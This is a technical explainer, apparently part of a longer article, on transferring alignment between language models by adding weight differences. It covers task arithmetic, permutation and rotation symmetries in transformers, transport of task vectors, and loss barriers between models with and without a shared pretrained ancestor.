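# Transferring alignment by weight differences: why the two models must share a pretrained ancestor

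## What it means to transplant alignment by a weight difference

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to compute its predictions, and training adjusts them. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point in training. Developers of open-weight models publish checkpoints that anyone can download.

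Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word over a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to do what a user asks or to decline a harmful request. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to do both. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and goes on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to adjust the model. The result is an aligned model, which developers often label "Chat" or "Instruct". *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions. The base model scored 36.4%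 and the Instruct version 80.5%.

Transplanting alignment means moving that second stage from one model to another by arithmetic, without any training. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights and adds the difference to the weights of a different model.

### The subtraction and the addition

Write θ_A for the weights of a base model and θ_aligned for the weights of its aligned version. The alignment delta is their difference, taken weight by weight:

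τ = θ_aligned − θ_A

An alignment delta is one kind of task vector, the general name for a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights, whatever the fine-tuning was for. The transplant adds τ to a second model with weights θ_B:

θ_new = θ_B + ατ

Here θ_A is the source base, θ_B is the target base, and α is the scaling coefficient, a single number that sets how much of the delta to add. A made-up model with three weights illustrates the whole procedure.

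| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source base θ_A | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Aligned model θ_aligned | 0.58 | −1.25 | 2.00 |
| Alignment delta τ | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Target base θ_B | 0.47 | −1.10 | 2.06 |
| Transplant, α = 1 | 0.55 | −1.15 | 2.06 |
| Transplant, α = 0.5 | 0.51 | −1.125 | 2.06 |

Alignment did not change the third weight, so the target keeps its own value there. The first two weights change by the same amounts as in the source but start from different values, so the transplanted model matches neither the aligned source nor the original target. If the target were θ_A itself, the sum at α = 1 would be the aligned model.

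Adding the delta requires only that the two models have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other. A computer can calculate the sum whether or not weight 2 has the same function in both models.

### Why people want it

Lin and colleagues start from the problem that developers have to repeat the alignment process for each new pretrained version, and anyone who has adapted the old version to a particular language or field has to repeat that work too. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, a study from Meta, say that updated base models come out almost once a month. The repeated work is both difficult and expensive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, explain that RLHF requires criteria for good behaviour, human judgements and a reward model, which tends to overfit those judgements. They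 also describe the training phase as unstable and note that it keeps several language models in memory at once.

Sometimes the obstacle is missing data rather than money. Meta released the weights of both LLaMA-2 and its chat version, but Huang and colleagues could not obtain the data behind the chat version's RLHF. The subtraction avoids this problem because it needs only the two published sets of weights. Without the data, however, they could not train a fair comparison model, and they leave open whether the delta can fully replace RLHF. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that privacy rules or storage limits can make even an organisation's own original fine-tuning data unavailable by the time a new base model appears.

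### Where the method came from

The technique builds on *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term "task vector" and showed that simple sums of such vectors change a model's behaviour predictably.

Their best-known addition experiment used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs and satellite images, and subtracted the original weights from each copy to get its task vector. They then added pairs of these vectors to the original CLIP. On average, each resulting model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models it replaced.

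To test whether negation could remove an unwanted behaviour, they used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. They first fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect came from the particular direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights.

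Ilharco and colleagues wrote their formula for any model of the same architecture, but their experiments only combined models fine-tuned from the same pretrained starting point, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Both the CLIP and the GPT-2 results therefore show a task vector applied to the base model it came from. This was still the normal setting in 2025, when *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* described task arithmetic as usually assuming one shared initialization. A transplant to a new base model drops this assumption, and how much that reduces the transplant's effectiveness depends on how the two base models are related.

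### Three relations between source and target

In the mildest case, the target is the source base, or its aligned version, fine-tuned for some other purpose, and it may have lost part of its alignment. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary datasets in Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. Across the fully fine-tuned models, the average share of harmful answers to 550 dangerous questions was 22.16%, against 2.18% for the original chat model. Adding a safety vector, a weight difference built to isolate refusal from general helpfulness, reduced the share to 4.68% and lowered task performance by about half a percentage point. This is direct evidence about safety, but it comes from a single model family, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave transfer from one language model to another for future work.

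The target may instead be the source base after continued pretraining, meaning further next-word training on new text. The source base is then the shared ancestor of the aligned model and the target, and the transplant usually works, often surprisingly well. Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 further on 3.1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Traditional Chinese. They then added a "chat vector", their name for the weight difference between the English-centred chat model and its base. GPT-4 scored the result 7.03 out of 10 on a translated set of 80 questions. The same Chinese base scored 6.13 after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples.

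Successive releases of a model are a similar case. Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base and report that the 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct model's average performance. They count a base as updated whether it was pretrained further or pretrained anew, so the result is better evidence about updates within a product line than about continued pretraining.

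Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test on checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose intermediate checkpoints are public. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight differences to other checkpoints. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Adding the difference from a nearby checkpoint raised this to 77.1%, while adding the one from a much earlier checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%. So even when two models share a history, enough pretraining between them can turn a useful difference into a harmful one.

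The hardest target is a model with the same architecture but no shared ancestor, because it was pretrained independently. Rinaldi and colleagues took two CLIP models pretrained separately on different image collections. They fine-tuned one to read house numbers and added the task vector, unchanged, to the other. The second model's accuracy on that task fell by 22 percentage points from 45.97%. On satellite images it fell by 7.62 points from 49.02%. They then used neuron matching to find which parts of the two networks correspond, and rearranged the task vector to fit the second model before adding it. The losses became gains of 3.64 points on house numbers and 4.95 points on satellite images.

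Those gains are real but small compared with direct fine-tuning, which took the source model above 95% on both tasks. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) judge that earlier transfer methods fall significantly short of direct fine-tuning, and report that their own method narrows the gap substantially. The CLIP experiments test only classification, though, so small gains there are weak evidence that refusal of harmful requests would also transfer.

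### How much to add

The scaling coefficient α matters a good deal. At α = 0 the target model is unchanged, at α = 1 it receives the whole delta, and a negative α pushes it away from the trained behaviour, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Ilharco and colleagues chose α by trying several values on held-out validation data, while Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

Huang and colleagues found the trade-off in Chinese-LLaMA, another model with continued pretraining in Chinese. With the full chat vector, it scored 7.07 out of 10, but only 65% of its answers were in Chinese. With half the vector, all of its answers were in Chinese, but its score fell to 4.61. When they first fine-tuned the model on Chinese instructions, half the vector fixed the language problem without lowering the score. They give no rule for finding the best α, so although a transplant needs no training, choosing a good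 α still requires examples to test it on.

### How much arrived

A transplanted model's raw score says little until one knows where the target started and where ordinary training would have taken it. The recovered fraction puts the three together:

recovered fraction = (transplanted score − target base score) / (directly trained score − target base score)

A value of 1 means the transplant gained as much as direct training, 0 means it gained nothing, and a negative value means it made the model worse. The formula also works for rates that should fall, such as the share of harmful answers, because both differences then change sign. The next table shows the values calculated from Lin and colleagues' scores for the Llama 3.1 8B base with the Llama 3.0 delta, using the official Instruct model as the directly trained one.

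| Test | Target base | With the delta | Official Instruct | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 1.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 0.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 0.34 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 1.14 |
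| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −0.28 |

The weight difference transferred all of the gain in instruction following and about a third of the gain in competition mathematics, but general knowledge fell slightly. Averaging the six scores would hide these differences.

The recovered fraction is also a stricter measure than the ratio behind Cao and colleagues' 95%. On MMLU, their 70-billion-weight transplant scored 81.7 against 83.4 for the official model, a ratio of 98%. But the untouched base already scored 78.5, or 94% of the official score, so the transplant recovered 0.65 of the available gain.

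When direct training adds only a few points, as on ARC Challenge, the denominator is small and measurement noise can change the fraction a lot. The official Instruct model is also an imperfect stand-in for a directly trained one, since Cao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 had more thorough post-training than Llama 3. Part of the shortfall on MATH may therefore come from Llama 3's older, weaker alignment recipe, which no transplant could make up for. Fine-tuning both base models on the same data, as Lin and colleagues did with OLMo 2, removes this doubt, but most people attempting a transplant lack the data and compute to do it.

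## Why a weight difference is tied to the model it came from

An alignment delta is useful only if the weight at each position has the same function in the target base as in the source base. This is almost never true if the two models were pretrained independently. A network can produce exactly the same outputs with its internal parts stored in a different order, and that order depends on the random weights it started from.

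### Two neurons in a different order

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer. A first weight matrix W1 turns the input x into one number per neuron, a fixed function σ acts on each of those numbers separately, and a second matrix W2 combines the results:

f(x) = W2 σ(W1 x + b1)

A common choice for σ is relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Now take a permutation matrix P. Multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back. Change the weights like this:

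W1 → P W1,  b1 → P b1,  W2 → W2 Pᵀ

Because σ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The changed network therefore computes

W2 Pᵀ σ(P(W1 x + b1)) = W2 Pᵀ P σ(W1 x + b1) = W2 σ(W1 x + b1)

which is the original output for every possible input. This is permutation symmetry, and Rinaldi and colleagues start from the same derivation.

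A network with two neurons can show the damage. Let f(x) = relu(x1) − relu(x2). The first neuron responds to x1, the second responds to x2, and the output weights are [1, −1]. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the x1 term and changes nothing else. The output weights become [2, −1], and the task vector is τ = [1, 0]. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its output weights are [−1, 1].

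| Network | Output weights | Function | Output for x = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1, −1] | relu(x1) − relu(x2) | 2 |
| Original + τ | [2, −1] | 2 relu(x1) − relu(x2) | 5 |
| Swapped | [−1, 1] | relu(x1) − relu(x2) | 2 |
| Swapped + τ | [0, 1] | relu(x1) | 3 |
| Swapped + reordered τ, which is [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2 relu(x1) − relu(x2) | 5 |

Adding τ unchanged to the swapped network removes the x2 term and keeps the x1 term. Scaling τ doesn't fix this, because ατ = [α, 0] changes only the weight on x2. Adding the reordered difference instead gives the right result.

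The original and swapped networks give the same output for every input, but the correct weight difference is [1, 0] for one and [0, 1] for the other, so comparing outputs cannot show how to reorder τ. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves more generally that any procedure for finding the right correspondence between two models needs information from inside them.

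### The transport rule

A function-preserving transformation, written π, is a change to the weights that leaves every output of the model unchanged. The rule requires π to be linear, so that π(u + v) = π(u) + π(v). It also requires π to preserve the output for every setting of the weights, not only for θ_A, because alignment has moved the weights to θ_A + τ. Reordering neurons satisfies both conditions.

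Suppose the target base is a rearranged copy of the source base, θ_B = π(θ_A). Then

θ_B + π(τ) = π(θ_A) + π(τ) = π(θ_A + τ)

The right-hand side is a rearranged copy of the aligned model, so the two behave identically. Applying π to a task vector before adding it is called transport. The argument also holds with a scaling coefficient α, since θ_B + απ(τ) is a rearranged copy of θ_A + ατ.

Similar algebra shows what happens without transport:

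θ_B + τ = π(θ_A + π⁻¹(τ))

The transplanted model behaves like the source base with a shuffled copy of the delta τ added to it. The shuffled delta contains the same values as τ but adds them to the wrong weights, so it has the same effect as τ only in special cases, such as when π changes nothing.

Sweeney tested the rule on real language models by making a target for which π was known. To make it, Sweeney copied the base model, randomly reordered the copy's internal coordinates, and flipped the signs of some of them. Sweeney then took an adapter, a compact form of weight difference, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added it to the copy in three ways. The figures are classification accuracies.

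| Model | Source with adapter | Rearranged base alone | Adapter unchanged | Adapter reordered, signs ignored | Adapter fully transported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.945 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.944 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.950 |

Full transport recovered nearly all of the gain. The unchanged adapter still recovered 23% on Qwen and 14% on TinyLlama, probably because Sweeney rearranged only the channel that connects the layers and left the neurons inside each layer in their old order. The column without signs shows that, on Qwen, getting the order right but the signs wrong was worse than not reordering at all.

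This is a single-author company preprint about sentiment classification, so it is not evidence that a safety delta survives transport between real models. But the algebra already guarantees the result for an exact copy, and the experiment mainly confirms that rounding errors do not spoil it. Sweeney also transported steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations (its internal values while it runs) to change its behaviour. In TinyLlama, the refusal vector's effect changed by at most about 0.00002.

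Two models whose neurons are ordered independently would have very few in the same position by chance. A random reordering of a layer of n neurons leaves any given neuron in place with probability 1/n, so the expected number left in place is n × 1/n = 1, whatever the layer's width. A feed-forward layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, has 11,008 neurons, and on average only one of them would receive the change meant for it. A match in one layer doesn't make matches in the next more likely, because each feed-forward layer has its own independent reordering (*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, 2025). Over OLMo-7B's 32 layers, the expected total is 32 neurons out of 352,256.

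### Symmetries of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, and two transformers can differ in more than neuron order. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back to it.

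An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which determine how much one token draws on another, and a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which determine what it takes over. For tokens with vectors x_m and x_n, the head computes the score

(W_Q x_m)ᵀ (W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_n

A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head averages the token vectors in those proportions and multiplies the average by W_O W_V.

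An attention block sums the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads does not change the result as long as each head's four matrices move together. Parts of different heads cannot be mixed, however. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a check in which swapping a single coordinate between two heads changed the output, as did reordering the queries without their keys. Rinaldi and colleagues call mixing between heads "head contamination" and criticize earlier matching methods for it. Even without such mixing, a toy attention layer with two heads of width four has 663,552 reorderings that preserve its output.

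Within a head there is much more freedom, since the matrices only act through the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V. For any invertible matrices M and N, the following changes leave both products as they were:

W_Q → M W_Q,  W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

W_V → N W_V,  W_O → W_O N⁻¹

The invertible matrix M can mix all the coordinates of a head, so one coordinate of a query in the first model need not match any single coordinate in the second. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore describes each head by its two matrix products instead of its four matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that two attention layers without rotary position encoding that have the same outputs can differ only by a reordering of heads and by invertible changes of this kind, except for a negligible set of weights.

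#### What rotary position encoding rules out

Many current language models, including the Llama family, use rotary position encoding to represent the order of words. The method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then contains a rotation R that depends on the distance between the two tokens:

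x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_n

M and its inverse are no longer adjacent, so they cancel only if M commutes with R (the order of multiplying them makes no difference) at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that only matrices that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately meet this condition. A head of width D then has D free numbers in its query-key product instead of D². Morrow (2026) derives the same count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, a matching method that reorders a head's query and key coordinates in any way changes the function of a rotary model.

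Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which a group of query heads shares one key head and one value head, so the heads in a group must share the same M. Morrow uses the example of Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads of width 128 in 8 groups. Without sharing or rotary encoding, each layer's query-key products would have 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 free numbers. Sharing cuts this to 131,072, and by Morrow's formula rotary encoding cuts it further to 8 × 128 = 1,024.

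This reduction applies only to the query and key matrices. The value-output symmetry does not depend on the position encoding, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes. The heads of a group must also share N, but by the same count that still leaves 131,072 free numbers per layer.

#### Rotating the residual stream

Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size. The usual version in recent language models, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division does not depend on the direction of the vector. So without gains, for any rotation (strictly, any orthogonal matrix) G,

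RMSNorm(Gx) = G RMSNorm(x)

The gains spoil this because they treat the coordinates differently. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, remove them by a standard trick, which is to multiply the gains γ into the matrix W that comes next:

W RMSNorm_γ(x) = W Diag(γ) RMSNorm(x)

After that, one can rotate the whole residual stream if every matrix that touches it follows suit:

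matrices that read the stream: W → W Gᵀ

matrices that write to it: W → G W

All layers must use the same G because they all add to the same residual stream. Rinaldi and colleagues avoid this constraint by adding a permutation to the shortcut that carries the stream past each block, but an ordinary checkpoint has no place to store that permutation.

Sweeney proves that if the gains stay separate and distinguish every pair of coordinates, a model with RMSNorm allows only reorderings and sign flips of individual coordinates. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the mean, so the only sign flip it allows is flipping all coordinates at once. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and the raw output scores changed by at most 0.000128. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8.

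Absorbing the gains multiplies them into the next matrix. This operation is not linear in the gains and the matrix together, so the transport rule does not cover it. If alignment changed the gains, one has to absorb them in the base model and the aligned model separately, then subtract. Multiplying the old gains into a finished delta leaves out the effect of the change in gains.

#### Reordering and rescaling in feed-forward layers

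A plain feed-forward block is the one-hidden-layer network from the start of this section, so reordering its neurons likewise leaves the output unchanged. With relu, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the output unchanged, because relu(cz) = c relu(z).

Even when the neurons are in the same order, rescaling them can make a transferred weight difference give the wrong result. In the two-neuron network, if the first neuron's incoming weight is doubled and its output weight is halved to 0.5, adding the original difference of 1 gives 1.5 × relu(2x1). This equals 3 × relu(x1), but fine-tuning produced 2 × relu(x1). Halving the difference to 0.5, to match the output weight, gives the intended doubling.

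Llama-style models use a gated feed-forward block with three matrices:

W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and φ is usually a smooth function called SiLU. A reordering has to move the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down together. For any diagonal matrix S without zeros on its diagonal, a rescaling can go through the ungated branch:

W_up → S W_up,  W_down → W_down S⁻¹

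The gate cannot take part. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives the reason: scaling the input of SiLU does not simply scale its output.

Each of these changes, except absorbing the gains, multiplies the weight matrices by fixed matrices on one side or both. These multiplications are linear, so the transport rule applies and the delta undergoes the same multiplications as the weights. For instance, if the target's query weights are M W_Q, the query part of the delta becomes M τ_Q. The list may not be complete for a whole model. Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterises all the symmetries across the layers of a deep network.

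### Features with no counterpart

The transport rule assumed that θ_B = π(θ_A) exactly. This does not hold for two independently pretrained models, because they compute different functions and π preserves the function. The models store shared features in different places, and they may also have learned different features. A suitable π can correct for the different placement, but it cannot add a feature that the target base model never learned.

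The small network can show this too. Compare f(x) = relu(x1) − relu(x2) with

g(x) = relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x2 − x1)

Whenever neither input is negative, both networks output x1 − x2, so they perform equally well if the training data contain only such inputs. Fine-tuning f to compute 2x1 − x2 strengthened a neuron that responds to x1 alone, and g has no such neuron. With output weights a and b, g computes a(x1 − x2) when x1 is larger and b(x2 − x1) when x2 is larger. Neither expression can match 2x1 − x2 across its range of inputs, whatever the values of a and b. The task vector changes only the output weights, and this remains true however the neurons are reordered or rescaled, so no transported version of it can make g compute the target function. Training g directly could still do so by changing the first layer.

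To see how much of the mismatch between real language models is of this second kind, Sweeney compared the activations of models from separate pretraining runs and counted the residual coordinates that matched the same partner, with the same sign, on several kinds of text. There were 28 out of 896 between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 10 out of 2,048 between two TinyLlama versions.

Sweeney also tried to predict the activations of one 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from those of the other on unseen text. One-to-one maps did worse than always guessing the average. A rotation explained 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. The residual symmetry permits only rotations and an overall scaling, so by this measure it does not explain most of the difference between the two models.

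Li and Shen report more hopeful results. They searched over most of the symmetries above at once and measured the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two models. For two versions of Pythia-6.9B, one trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, the barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For a pair of OLMo-7B models, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53, which is still a serious obstacle.

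The low Pythia figure also makes the match look better than it is, because Li and Shen fitted the transformations on text from the same source as the test. They checked other abilities on smaller Pythia models. In the models with one billion weights, the barrier was only 0.23, but the mixture of the two matched models answered 64.4% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for an original model.

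If a barrier remains after matching, either no good π exists or the search missed it. Tran and colleagues found no low-loss line between transformers trained from scratch on large datasets, but they warn that this doesn't prove none exists. Nobody has the full list of symmetries to search, and there is generally no way to prove that a given match is the best one.

Rinaldi and colleagues believe that a modest amount of data or a better matching criterion would recover most of what their CLIP transfers lost. That is hard to believe for language models given Sweeney's 15% figure, though the figure comes from a single pair of models and measures activations rather than transfer success.

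## How shared pretraining keeps two models compatible

Two models that continue training from the same checkpoint start with the same neurons in the same places. Whether they stay compatible depends on how much the later training changes them. Researchers usually test this by mixing the two sets of weights. The mixed model still works if the two are compatible, and usually fails badly if they aren't.

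### Measuring the loss barrier

For two models with weights θ_1 and θ_2, the mixtures are the points on the straight line between them:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2, with λ between 0 and 1

The loss L measures how badly a model predicts. For language models it is usually in nats per token, and one extra nat means that the model gives the correct next token about 37% of the probability it gave before. Two formulas for the loss barrier are in use, and they differ in the level from which they measure the rise in loss:

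mean version: max over λ of L(θ_λ) − ½[L(θ_1) + L(θ_2)]

chord version: max over λ of L(θ_λ) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_1) + λL(θ_2)]

Li and Shen used the mean version for the barriers in the previous section. *BUMP* (2026) gives the same formula but states it only for models with nearly equal loss. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining runs, uses the chord version. Suppose the two models have losses of 2.0 and 3.0 and the loss rises evenly from one to the other. The line has no bump, so the chord version gives 0, but the mean version gives 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. A base that has had a lot of extra training on Chinese or code may well differ from its ancestor by that much on English text, so the chord version is safer for checking a transplant.

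Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, distinguish this from ordinary mode connectivity, which requires only a low-loss path, straight or curved. Researchers have found curved paths between many independently trained networks, but these aren't evidence that the neurons match, because a curved path can lead from one ordering of the neurons to another. According to Yao and colleagues, straight low-loss paths commonly appear when the models share an early part of their training or when someone has aligned their neurons afterwards.

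The two-neuron network from the previous section shows why reordering creates a barrier. The original and swapped networks both compute relu(x1) − relu(x2). Mixing them averages each neuron with the other one, and for non-negative inputs the mixture outputs (1 − 2λ)²(x1 − x2). For x = (3, 1), where the correct output is 2, this gives:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
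| Squared error | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 0 |

The barrier is 4, even though the two networks compute exactly the same function.

Measuring the barrier between real models takes eleven evaluations and no training. One computes the loss of the mixtures at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 on the same held-out text, then applies either formula. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) uses steps of 0.1 and 24 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. *Learned, Then Lost* uses 21 values of λ. A coarse grid can miss the top of a narrow peak, so the measured barrier is a lower bound.

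Interpolating between two models' weights can give a model with lower loss than either, even when the line between them also has a loss barrier. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports such cases, with a drop in accuracy matching the barrier, and therefore measures the barrier from the low points of the loss curve. For a transplant, it is worth plotting both loss and a task score along the whole line.

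### Early evidence from image classifiers

The experiments that established linear mode connectivity, in 2019 and 2020, used image classifiers that were tiny by the standards of current language models. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps and made two copies. They finished training both on the same data, but with a different random order and different random image alterations for each. They then evaluated 30 mixtures of the two finished networks. They measured the mean version of the barrier, in classification error, and counted anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

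When the two copies separated at step 0, all but the smallest network failed the test. The copies started with identical random weights, yet mixing their trained weights raised the error to the level of random guessing. Separating the copies later made this increase smaller, and surprisingly little training before the split was enough to eliminate it.

| Network | Images | Earliest branching point without a barrier | Share of training completed |
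|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared history, and Inception-v3 failed the test at every branching point tried.

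Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies the full training time after branching. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the result depended on the state of the network at the branching point. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the branching experiment with a deeper network, ResNet-110, and finds the same decline in the barriers.

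It would be a mistake to apply the percentages to language models. Both copies also continued training on the same images, whereas continued pretraining usually brings in new text. The experiment shows that a network soon becomes insensitive to the order of its data, but changing the data itself is a harder test.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied a case closer to that of a fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet twice on each of several new image collections, and also trained pairs of the same network on those collections from random weights. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. They found clear barriers between two models trained from random weights, again even when both started from the same weights.

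They also measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each pair:

| New images | Two fine-tuned models | Two models trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

The X-ray row shows that distance alone does not explain the barrier. The models trained from random weights were only 28% further apart than the fine-tuned ones, but they still had a barrier between them. Their internal features differed much more than the distance suggests. On centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned pair scored 0.82 in an early layer and the other pair scored 0.009. The measure ignores the order of the neurons, so the low score, taken at face value, means that the two networks had learned different features rather than the same features in a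 different order.

### What recent work on language models adds

The result from image classifiers seems to hold for ordinary post-training. Wang mixed the weights of base models with those of their Instruct versions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the four pairs had a barrier. The loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the Instruct end to the base end, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower.

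Long fine-tuning does not necessarily break the connection either. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on mathematics for 20,000 steps and saved 15 checkpoints. They mixed the weights of each checkpoint with those of the starting model in different proportions and tested the mixtures on GSM8K. For every checkpoint, accuracy changed smoothly as the proportions changed, without a pronounced drop in the middle.

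Continued pretraining on a very large scale is a different case. Qwen2.5-Coder descends from the Qwen2.5 base, but its developers trained it on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Baumann and colleagues mixed the published 7-billion-weight checkpoints of the two models and tested them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, whose scores they averaged.

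| Model | MBPP | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.4 | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Mixtures of the two models also did worse than either model alone at 1.5 and 3 billion weights. One model in each pair descends directly from the other, yet they are not linearly connected, so a shared ancestor is not enough by itself. The Chinese LLaMA-2 base, where adding a chat vector worked well, had gone through 3.1 billion tokens of continued pretraining. That is less than a thousandth of Coder's amount, and its weights had probably moved much less.

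Wang found the same break in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with rises of 6.7 to 7.8 nats, close to the 8.10 that Li and Shen measured between two OLMo-7B models before matching their neurons. But Wang's figures probably overstate the barrier, because Wang describes the loss as rising all the way to the base end of the line, where a complete base model should predict Wikipedia text well. Most likely, Wang mixed only the transformer blocks and left parts such as the embeddings and the output layer at the specialised model's values. The same doubt applies to the one Instruct model that failed Wang's test, Llama-3.2-1B, whose loss rose by 2.68 nats. Wang's paper is also a single-author preprint, and Wang writes in the discussion that the study did not measure barriers, although an earlier section reports them. The Coder result is more reliable because Baumann and colleagues found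 it independently with complete checkpoints.

### Why neurons keep their functions

At the start of training, the neurons in a layer have random weights and no particular function. The architecture doesn't determine which of them will come to detect, say, a question mark. A neuron that happens to respond slightly more to some useful pattern receives larger updates for it and specialises further, and the next layer adjusts its weights to use that neuron. Moving the function to another neuron would then require coordinated changes in both layers, and those changes would not lower the loss.

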